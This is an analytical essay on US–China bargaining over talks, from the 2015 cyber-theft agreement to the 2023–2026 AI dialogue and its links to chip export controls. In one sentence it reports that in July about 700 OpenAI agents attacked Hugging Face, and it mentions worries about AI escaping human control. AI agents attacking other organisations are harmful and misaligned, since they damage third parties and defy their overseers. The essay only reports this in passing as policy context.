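In the dispute over commercial hacking, the United States wanted restraint more than China did, because American companies had more trade secrets to lose. The two governments had set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American firms, and Beijing suspended the group in protest. Beijing demanded that Washington withdraw the charges, but Washington did not. The suspension put little pressure on the Americans because they had mostly used the group to complain.

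Washington then gave Beijing more reason to want an agreement. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreigners who profited from hacking, and at the end of August American newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington in late September for his first state visit. Early that month he sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, to negotiate with American officials for several days. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the commercial advantage of its companies.

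Within a few weeks, Beijing had become the more eager side. Washington still had more to gain on hacking in general, but as Xi's visit approached, Beijing had more to lose from a delay. In Rubinstein's terms, Washington had become the patient player, because it could impose sanctions before, during or after the visit, while the date of the visit was fixed. The usual worry about summits is the opposite, that an American president anxious for a result will give too much away.

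It is harder to say what each side gave up. Washington held back the sanctions it had threatened. Beijing accepted a distinction it had long resisted, between spying for national security and stealing for companies, but it denied ever doing the second, so the promise required no admission. The deal did not cover ordinary espionage, including the theft of more than 20 million people's records from the US government's personnel office. American officials blamed China for that theft, which had caused much of the anger in Washington that summer.

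People began arguing over compliance almost at once. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement. FireEye, another security company, reported the following June that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye suggested that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hacking and the American indictments had all contributed.

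In March 2018 the US trade representative accused China of breaking its promise, in a report that the Trump administration used to justify tariffs. In November a senior National Security Agency official said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. Beijing denied the accusations. They came partly from people who needed a case for tariffs, but in December prosecutors also brought detailed charges against two men they tied to China's Ministry of State Security. The fall in detected break-ins was probably real, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it reflected fewer attacks or more careful ones.

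The agreement created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration replaced it with a broader dialogue on law enforcement that met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

Washington came to regret the deal, and the Los Angeles Times counts it among those in which Beijing won easier terms by claiming to be behind. That criticism fits the 2015 terms poorly, because they bound both governments equally and Washington had little commercial theft of its own to stop. A better criticism is that Washington had the most leverage in the weeks before the state visit and gave it up for a promise it could not verify. The more eager side can lose in this way even without offering anything extra to get a deal.

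### Comparing the outcomes

The entries below separate the three suspensions of 2022 to 2024, because their results differ.

| Case | More eager side | Request in return | Talks withheld? | Concession | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms talks, 1969 | Moscow until June, then less clear | Soviet help on Vietnam and the Middle East | Delayed about five months | A message forwarded to Hanoi; little else traceable to the delay | Talks opened in November; two agreements in 1972 |
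| Contacts cut after Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Washington | None stated at first; later the removal of a police institute from the Entity List | Yes, for up to fifteen months | None visible for military contacts; the delisting for cooperation on drugs | Restored in November 2023 |
| Defence ministers' meeting, 2023 | Washington | An end to sanctions on Li | Yes | None | Xi dismissed Li; Austin met his successor |
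| Nuclear consultations, 2024 | Washington | An end to arms sales to Taiwan | Yes | None | No further round before Biden left office |
| Cyber agreement, 2015 | Washington on hacking; Beijing as the visit approached | Beijing wanted no sanctions before the visit | Beijing had suspended the working group in 2014 | Washington held back sanctions; Beijing made a promise | Disputed compliance; dialogue lapsed after 2017 |

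The size of the demand seems to matter more than the eagerness of the other side. Beijing got Washington to remove an institute from a trade list but not to stop arming Taiwan, and Nixon did not get Moscow to abandon Hanoi. Both large demands concerned a commitment to a third party, which the eager government could not drop without alarming other allies. The sanctions on Li are an exception, because Washington kept them even though lifting them would have harmed American security very little. But by then the dispute was public, and Biden would have appeared to be making a concession to get a meeting that other countries' defence ministers get without one.

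This evidence suggests that a US president could grant a demand for looser chip controls more easily than one about Taiwan, because the United States has not promised any ally that it will keep a particular chip from China. Looser controls would still be a much larger concession than the institute, and one that Congress would notice.

Most of the suspensions that Beijing announced publicly look more like signals of displeasure than attempts to win a concession. A government that wants a concession has to say what it would accept, and in August 2022 the foreign ministry did not. Suspending contacts also carries risks for the side that does it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from Austin. If the incident had led to a clash, the lack of contact would have hurt both countries. No clash followed, so the refusal did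 no visible harm, which may make it easier for Beijing to suspend contacts again.

Beijing gained least from withholding talks in 2014, and Washington got its best result in 2015 by threatening something other than a refusal to talk. An eager side can get a meeting quickly if it can credibly threaten to harm the other side for refusing. But the threat may not secure compliance, and the same method may not work on AI, where it would itself tie the talks to other issues.

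### Attempts that leave no trace

These cases come from news reports, so they overrepresent public protests and underrepresent attempts to bargain, both successful and failed. If a diplomat privately asks for looser export controls, is refused, and attends the talks anyway, newspapers have nothing to report. The same is true if the other government agrees and announces the change as a routine revision. Public suspensions are easy to find because the government that suspends the talks wants the public to notice, and such a government may care less about winning concessions.

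The 1969 case shows how much the public record can leave out. Nixon said in public and to congressional leaders that progress on one front was not a condition of progress on the other. Kissinger described the letter allowing for a deliberate delay, and his own offer in April, in his 1979 memoirs, and the government released the papers themselves even later. A researcher with only the public record of 1969 might have concluded that the new administration was simply slow. Almost all the available evidence for 2015 and for 2022 to 2024 comes from the public record.

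Reuters reported in May 2023, citing people familiar with the policy and internal messages, that the State Department had held back human rights sanctions and export controls on China after the balloon incident to limit damage to the relationship. If so, Washington made a concession to keep diplomacy going, possibly without Beijing having to ask. The delay could also have been ordinary caution, with the same measures imposed a few months later.

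It is not clear how the missing cases would change the table's results. Quiet concessions would suggest that the more eager side gives up more than the table shows, while quiet refusals to make concessions would suggest that it gives up less. A search for more quiet concessions could start with small administrative changes in the days around a resumption of talks, such as the delisting of the police institute. Quiet refusals would be harder to find because the talks go ahead and policy stays the same.

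## The official US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

At Woodside on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI and restored military contacts. Neither seems to have needed much persuading. Both governments had signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain two weeks earlier, and the Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. Although the United States had tightened its chip controls on 17 October, Xi still came to California, and there is no public sign that he made AI talks depend on a change in the rules.

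### Geneva in the official statements and in memory

The first meeting took six months to arrange. Sullivan and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold it that spring. In April, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in Beijing that it was a few weeks away. Two governments that had never officially discussed AI could easily need that long, so the wait is not evidence that either was stalling.

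The delegations met on 14 May 2024 and issued separate statements the next day, but no joint one. The White House said the two sides had exchanged views on managing AI's risks, and that the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Keaten and Chan note that the White House gave no details. According to Geopolitechs, the concerns were probably about surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese foreign ministry agreed that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, and protested American restrictions.

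Each delegation had therefore brought an older dispute to the talks. The American complaint fit the agenda better, because the agenda included misuse. But a Chinese delegate who had just heard Washington accuse his government of abusing AI could reasonably have felt free to complain about chips. On this reading, the two sides were trading grievances, and the Chinese protest was not necessarily an opening bid in a negotiation.

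People who attended remember a worse meeting than the official statements describe. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, which the Chinese abruptly dashed. They spoke two years later, and disappointment can grow in that time. The official descriptions are no more reliable, because governments call nearly every meeting constructive. The accounts agree on the facts, though. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) also describes Chinese delegates trying to reverse the tightening of American technology limits. It remains unclear how much of the day they spent on this and how much on risk.

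Three weeks after Geneva, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said his government was interested in further talks. One possible topic, according to China-US Focus, was how each country aligns its most advanced systems with human values. Beijing had also signalled interest, but its statement focused on carrying out what the two presidents had agreed in California. It was more concerned with keeping up the relationship than with setting a topic for the next meeting.

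### The second round and the Lima statement

Sullivan flew to Beijing in late August 2024, and the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks at a suitable time, but it never took place. There was no formal discussion of AI risks between Geneva and the spring of 2026, according to the newsletter aisafetychina (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

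It is uncertain why the second round never took place. The simplest explanation is the American election, which was ten weeks away when Sullivan left Beijing. Chinese officials had little reason to negotiate with people who might soon be out of office, and after Trump won, the Biden team had no authority to promise anything beyond January. Each side had also got little of what it wanted in Geneva. Beijing may have withheld the second round to protest against chip controls, but it seems to have made no public announcement to that effect, as it did that July when it suspended nuclear consultations over arms sales to Taiwan. It seems more likely that the two sides ran out of time, although a quiet refusal would look the same from outside.

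Washington did get an agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The talks may have helped, but the published accounts of them do not mention nuclear weapons. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the statement was "a breaking of the seal", because it proved that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

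The nuclear statement is the clearest case in Biden's term of an eager Washington getting Beijing to agree to a written commitment, and Washington made no visible concession in return. On 2 December, about two weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales of the memory chips used in AI processors and added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist. But Beijing had not given up much either. Neither government had shown any wish to let a machine order a nuclear strike, and the statement included no way to verify compliance. An eager side may get a promise like this without concessions because the promise is easy to make.

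### A year without talks

The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and did not take up the dialogue. Others support Sullivan's account of its indifference, which on its own could be a defeated team's complaint about its successors. According to Geopolitechs, many people expected Trump to restart the talks but found his government lukewarm, and most of the bargaining over AI concerned chips and computing power. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said that American policymakers gave formal talks on AI governance almost no support because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

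Beijing put its effort into multilateral diplomacy rather than the bilateral talks. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which suited China's preference for forums in which developing countries have a voice. Some Chinese experts still wanted the bilateral talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them, and a month later Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither was speaking for the government. Even if the government also wanted the talks, it does not seem to have offered anything to change Washington's mind.

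### Mythos and the agreement in Beijing

Washington's attitude changed within weeks after Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. On the Sunday before Trump's trip to Beijing, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication on AI and would use the leaders' meeting to open the conversation, according to the Los Angeles Times. He said the form of that line of communication was still undecided.

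A negotiator trying to hide his interest would avoid making such a request in public a few days before a summit. But Beijing also signalled interest. Before the summit Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should race each other to the top on safety and "check brakes before setting off". *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge the two countries shared.

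Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two leaders agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. Bessent called the planned talks one of the meeting's three most important achievements, together with those on trade and investment. He said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no date or subject, and Beijing did not confirm Bessent's timetable.

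Others in the American government were less eager for the talks than Bessent. Trump's remarks about guardrails after the meeting were half-hearted, and in April the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. An observer in Beijing would have seen that the Treasury secretary plainly wanted the talks but the president didn't much care whether they happened. In the models of hidden valuations, this split should discourage China from asking for much, because the president has to approve any concession and may not value the talks enough to make one.

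### Eighteen weeks of waiting

The first exchange took place on 20 September, about eighteen weeks after Trump left Beijing, which was more than twice Bessent's upper estimate.

Neither government has fully explained the delay, and there is evidence that both contributed to it. American officials were still arguing in mid-September about whether to negotiate with China at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. Some doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Trump did not sound desperate for talks either. He accused China of stirring up opposition to American data centres, called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax", and repeatedly rejected calls to slow development.

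Beijing showed no hurry either. He Lifeng complained about recent American trade curbs when he spoke with Bessent by video in July, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 7 September a reporter from the news agency AFP asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether talks would take place in mid-September and what China hoped to get from them. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to 邵 and 冯's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (2026). About a week later, after an American researcher's warning about AI set off a public debate, the ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering".

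Chinese officials were probably becoming more worried at the same time. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that Xi had named loss of control as a risk in a prominent speech in July, and that Beijing was watching American accidents closely. In one of these, also in July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In September the head of China's spy service warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule, and an American official told the newspaper that the warning reflected the private views of Xi's government. Remler, the former State Department official, doubted that such worries would make Beijing want a negotiated solution, especially when it felt behind.

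If Beijing was worried but still in no hurry, it may have been holding out for better terms, or it may have seen no point in meeting a government that had not decided what it wanted. Scott Kennedy, who follows the Chinese economy at CSIS, suggested in mid-September that a lack of progress probably suited both Trump and Xi. He also thought it entirely unlikely that the two sides would meet on AI before the Washington summit. They met within days, so it is risky to infer much from a delay that has not yet ended.

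### Inside the trade consultations

The exchange of 20 September was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry mentioned it after a longer list of trade business, including reciprocal tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. Bessent and He presided. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that they discussed the risks and public benefits of AI, and agreed to set up the incident channel and hold another round in the last quarter of the year.

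It is unclear which government proposed putting AI there, but convenience explains much of the choice. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official for relations with China, and he already had a working relationship with He. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said few governments have a department for AI, so it is hard to know whom to call when something goes wrong.

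The arrangement also gave the talks more senior leaders. A vice-premier and a Treasury secretary can make decisions, not just exchange views as a White House adviser and the head of a foreign ministry department did at Geneva. But the more senior officials know less about testing AI models and have many other things to decide.

The choice of channel affects leverage more than any demand either side is known to have made. He Lifeng and Bessent also negotiate over trade, so either can delay agreeing to AI talks while asking for something else, without threatening to withhold them. Outsiders would not see this happen, so the absence of public threats is weaker evidence against such bargaining than it was at the time of the Geneva talks.

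AI talks now also depend on the trade calendar. Scheduling may explain the wait since May, because the two leads took up AI when they next met in person for trade talks. If the trade truce collapses, the AI talks could lose their venue even if neither side wants to stop them.

### What the leaders agreed in Washington

Xi arrived in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for a channel for communicating about AI incidents before the two presidents met. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Bessent had focused on this channel in the preparatory meetings. Washington therefore asked for the channel, or was at least more open about wanting it. Announcing the plan early made failure more embarrassing for American officials, and China could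 have used this to seek a late concession.

There is no sign that Beijing did. After the summit the White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a separate communication channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. Kelly and her co-authors wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. This is consistent with the White House announcement, since the leaders had agreed to talk but had not accepted any limit on what either country may build.

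Xi said that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, while Trump made clear that he did not want to slow down, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. These public remarks did not suggest that the United States was eager for talks. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and Trump wrote afterwards that Xi had seemed to like it. Three days later the Chinese foreign ministry was still calling the technology artificial intelligence. If Xi did praise the name, this time Beijing was offering the kind of status that Emerson thought a dependent party could easily give away.

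The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an important path for AI governance and said China was ready to maintain exchanges, while repeating that the United Nations should have the central role. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* also reports Bessent's more specific list of subjects: autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to people outside governments. The two statements differed in the same way as those after Geneva, with the American official describing problems to solve and the Chinese official describing a relationship.

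### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told a National Committee on US–China Relations dinner in New York that Washington had begun setting up the dialogue at Trump's direction, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the US would make AI a focus of its discussions with China in Shenzhen, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Ambassador Xie spoke at the same dinner. In ifeng's summary, he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and contacts between people, and did not mention AI talks.

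Two days later the state-owned China Daily published an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), that welcomed dialogue but complained that Washington was promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. Given the paper's ownership, this is some evidence that officials wanted readers to connect the two subjects. Like the Chinese protest after Geneva, the editorial set no condition for talks.

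The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented computing on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead and extended into an unplanned lunch. Xi had also welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, linked the hospitality to China's need to stop the spiral of export controls and said Trump was Xi's best option, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If she is right, Beijing did want looser chip controls but was trying to win them by courting Trump rather than by withholding AI talks. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and did not mention chips.

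The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced afterwards covers more than the Lima statement did, but it is less well documented. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account repeated Xi's general point about human control and named no limits on military systems. Either the Chinese preferred not to publish what they had accepted, or Bessent described a general remark as an agreement. He had a reason to want a result because he had called AI a focus of the trip.

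### The exchange due in November

There is no firm evidence that the delegations held the next round, postponed it or cancelled it. In late September Greer forecast another meeting on AI within a month. If that meeting happened, it was not the promised round, because EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as forthcoming on 17 November, with no public word on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, also said the round was due that month. United Daily News gave the date as 27 November and said that both governments had confirmed it, but that report is the only known source for the date.

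Whether the round took place matters greatly to the argument about leverage, because if Beijing postponed it over the chip rule, this would be the first clear case of either side withholding AI talks over export controls. If the round went ahead eleven days after the rule, Beijing passed up an obvious opportunity to withhold them.

Other contacts in the same fortnight make a general freeze in US–China talks unlikely. Naval and air officers from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss dangerous encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The new working group on farm trade first met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. In early December,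 officials were preparing for Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month. Beijing might still have held back on AI alone.

### Chip decisions around the meetings

Most of the decisions in the record suggest that Washington is not loosening chip controls to get AI talks. If it were, the loosening should cluster around the talks.

| AI diplomacy | Chip decision closest to it | Direction |
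|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | Wider limits on AI chips, 17 October | Tighter |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Some licences to supply Huawei revoked, 7 May | Tighter |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Limits on memory chips and 140 organisations, 2 December | Tighter |
| No official AI talks | H200 sales announced December 2025, approved January 2026 | Looser |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Licensed chips still not moving in September | No visible effect |
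| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 | Advanced chips kept out of the talks | No change |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Limits on rented computing, 16 November; tougher steps reportedly delayed | Tighter, but perhaps less than planned |

The pattern is only suggestive. Washington revised its controls often, so some revision would fall near almost any meeting, and each rule might have been stricter without the talks. The licences revoked before Geneva covered chips for Huawei's laptops and phones, which have little to do with training advanced AI. Still, Washington tightened its controls three times in a row around the AI meetings of the Biden years, so it seems unlikely that it was rewarding Beijing for attending.

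The January 2026 approval is the largest loosening in the period. The Commerce Department stopped refusing H200 licences by default and began to consider applications case by case, with conditions. The White House was not yet interested in AI talks, which weakens the argument an advocate of the claim could make, that the approval was an early concession meant to improve the atmosphere before Trump's trip. The approval also did little for Beijing, because the licensed chips were still not moving in mid-September (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

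In September, Greer said that high-quality chips needing a licence were "the crown jewels of American technology" and had not been part of the negotiations. A trade negotiator would want to say this even if chips had been discussed in private. But if Washington had promised Beijing chips in return for the dialogue, later policy should have reflected it, and the next known decision was the tighter rule of 16 November.

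The better evidence for the claim comes from the days before Shenzhen. According to HeadTopics, American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, which fits his remark about not insulting China just before a visit. The delay looks like a concession to protect the summit, though not necessarily its AI talks. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, including seats in farming states, and George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that a farm deal would help him there. AI talks may have made a friendly meeting somewhat more valuable, but Trump gave no hint that they were the reason for the delay.

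Bessent's behaviour is harder to reconcile with a trade of chips for talks. He was the American official who most visibly wanted the dialogue, yet he complained publicly that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia exports, and his own department helped write the new rule. If he believed the dialogue depended on looser controls, he should have urged restraint. Either he thought Beijing would keep talking whatever happened to chips, or he cared more about the controls than the dialogue.

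Trump did hint at one small concession. He told Fox News that week that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, might go to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. He did not link this to AI talks. Congress may also limit what he can deliver. According to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*, lawmakers hoped in December to use the annual defence bill to tighten oversight of chip licences and stop restricted chips from being rented through cloud services.

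### What rare earths and tariffs paid for

Washington has traded away export controls, but it did so to get minerals. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and in July it said it would grant them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the licences were part of a deal on rare earth magnets. That autumn Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended these measures for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October.

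In these cases one can identify the demand, the threat and the exchange, which nobody has done for AI talks. They also explain why Beijing might not withhold AI talks. A shortage of magnets stops American factories within weeks, whereas the loss of a dialogue would upset a few officials in a government that did not fully want it. When Washington tightened chip controls in December 2024, Beijing responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It did not announce an end to AI talks, perhaps because none were under way. Beijing later suspended the export ban, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, so it could use the ban again.

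The September 2026 package covered both trade and AI, but the trade items seem to balance on their own, so the AI items were not necessarily half of a bargain. The two governments supported lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to InfoCom, and extended a truce in which each holds back its harshest measures. Washington was still asking China to restore rare earth shipments to a proper level. One side may still have made a hidden concession, such as accepting a slightly worse tariff list to get the incident channel, but the published terms can be explained without one.

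The trade items also moved slowly. After Shenzhen, the tariff cuts still had no starting date, although both countries wanted them. These two governments take months to carry out even what they have agreed, so a delay in the AI talks is weak evidence of hard bargaining.

### Which side looked more eager

The most visible signs of eagerness tend to make Washington look like the more eager side. American officials brief reporters, predict dates and announce results, while the Chinese foreign ministry says only that the two sides are in communication. Bessent's forecast of four to eight weeks may have reflected a habit of salesmanship as much as his government's needs. What each side asked for, gave up or was willing to wait for is better evidence, though there is very little of it for some periods.

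At Woodside the two governments looked about equally interested. By the Geneva meeting, Washington was more eager to talk about AI risk. This is the best-supported judgement here, since official statements and participants' recollections are both consistent with it. Beijing may have been just as keen to meet, but for the sake of the relationship. Washington probably remained the more eager side from June 2024 until Biden left office, though there is little evidence of Beijing's attitude in those months. The Biden administration had reasons to want a second round and urged its successors to continue the talks, while Beijing had reasons to wait for the US election.

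In 2025 neither government showed much interest in talks. The calls to renew them came mainly from Chinese experts and former officials, so Beijing may have been slightly more eager, but this is a guess.

After Mythos appeared, Bessent and the officials around him wanted the dialogue more visibly than anyone in Beijing did. Trump's remarks make it less certain that the United States as a whole wanted it more. The gap may have narrowed over the summer, with Chinese officials more worried about losing control of AI and American officials divided over whether to negotiate. Judging confidently which side was more eager in July and August would require knowing who turned down which dates.

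From September to early December, Washington was probably the more eager side on AI, since it asked for the incident channel and made AI a focus of the Shenzhen trip. But Beijing put more visible effort into the meeting between the presidents, and it seemed to want relief from chip controls more than Washington wanted anything from the dialogue. Confirmation that the November round took place, or that one side postponed it, would be better evidence of which side was more eager in this period than any further statement by Bessent or the Chinese foreign ministry.

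## American arguments over the price of talking

Americans who argue about what the United States should concede for AI talks with China often disagree first about who wants the talks. The argument intensified in May 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering a dialogue. Domino Theory, an online magazine, found experts split over whether safety talks required tighter or looser export controls. Critics of the talks also have several separate worries, so addressing one may not resolve the others.

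### Technology, restraint and secrets

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. His main evidence is the talks in Geneva, where he says Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

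*MAD problem* (2026), an article on AI diplomacy, includes a stronger version of the Geneva story. People familiar with the talks said that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. If so, Beijing did hold the talks hostage to its demand. But these sources are unnamed, and both governments' statements describe an exchange of views on risk. If Chinese officials did make this demand, it failed. Washington didn't loosen the controls, and Xi still endorsed the statement on nuclear weapons that November.

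The best reply to McGuire is Beijing's behavior in September 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), China's foreign ministry listed eight results of the Washington summit, including the AI dialogue, without its usual complaint about technology restrictions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found this strange, because Xi had regularly raised export controls with Biden. He attributed the change to Beijing's growing confidence in Chinese chips. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, though American restrictions would also reduce that share. Beijing hasn't dropped the subject of restrictions altogether, as China Daily's November editorial showed.

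Another worry is that Washington restrains itself without being asked. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* argues that the administration ignored its own China hawks and resisted tougher export rules, partly to improve relations with Beijing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent pushed for action on chips for months, but advisers sceptical of commercial warfare and Trump's courtship of Xi delayed it. The delay gave China more time to get American chips through third countries.

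This is better evidence of a concession than anything Beijing is known to have demanded, but Washington was probably not protecting the AI talks. Trump was also reluctant to endanger a technology boom that the American economy increasingly depends on. Bessent blamed delays at the Commerce Department, saying that it "has the pen", according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. The administration had also been easing export controls since before the AI dialogue. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) described it easing its approach during the trade talks of July 2025. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributed the December 2025 decision on the H200 to fear of disrupting trade.

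The November rule may show some restraint. GZERO Media thinks officials designed it to avoid antagonising China too much. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented computing abroad supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power, and warns that Chinese companies could switch to renting from data centres inside the United States, which the rule doesn't cover. That gap could be a favour to Beijing, a favour to American cloud companies, or an oversight.

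Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that talks were likely to involve the theft of intellectual property. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment would deal with this by limiting what each side shares. The two governments could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before its release. They would not reveal any specialised biological knowledge that developers put into models, or the methods they use to make models disclose sensitive data. Singer also wants AI companies to help officials recognise what would reveal too much.

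Such limits may be hard to draw. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University points out in *MAD problem* that data for monitoring safety is hard to tell apart from data that helps developers build better models. The two governments could agree on common tests and each keep its own results private. That would protect their secrets, but neither would learn how dangerous the other's models are.

Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, thinks Washington has more to learn from talks than to lose. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her view that talking is how Americans find out where China is going with AI and where it has failed. Without talks, she asked, how would Washington understand Chinese vulnerabilities, much less exploit them? Her argument is a good answer to Blumenthal, but it also gives Chinese officials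 a reason to say as little as possible.

### Pleas of weakness and the standing a meeting gives

The complaint that Beijing wins easier terms by saying it is behind rests on precedents such as China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which the Los Angeles Times cites. That precedent is mixed. China asked for the allowances given to developing countries, but on one kind of farm subsidy it accepted a ceiling of 8.5%, between the 5% allowed to rich members and the 10% allowed to developing ones. For twelve years, it also let other members restrict surges of Chinese goods under looser rules than applied to goods from elsewhere.

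American officials say more loudly than Chinese officials that China is behind in AI, so Beijing would not be deceiving Washington by pleading weakness. It could still use that plea to ask for lighter obligations, such as an exemption from reporting certain incidents, but no such request is public. If Remler is right to doubt that Beijing would negotiate while it feels behind, Chinese weakness also makes an agreement harder to reach, whatever terms Washington offers.

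Other critics object that a meeting improves Beijing's reputation. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, says in *MAD problem* that China's stated concern about AI safety is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that either government might want talks that achieve nothing, because holding them would make it look like a responsible power.

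Some evidence suggests that meetings confer standing, but it concerns meetings between heads of government. In *State Visits and Leader Survival*, Malis and Smith (2021) found that foreign leaders who met the US president were less likely to lose office afterwards. They argue that a public meeting signals to a leader's opponents at home that the US supports him. The evidence is observational, so the pattern could partly reflect presidents preferring to meet leaders who already look secure.

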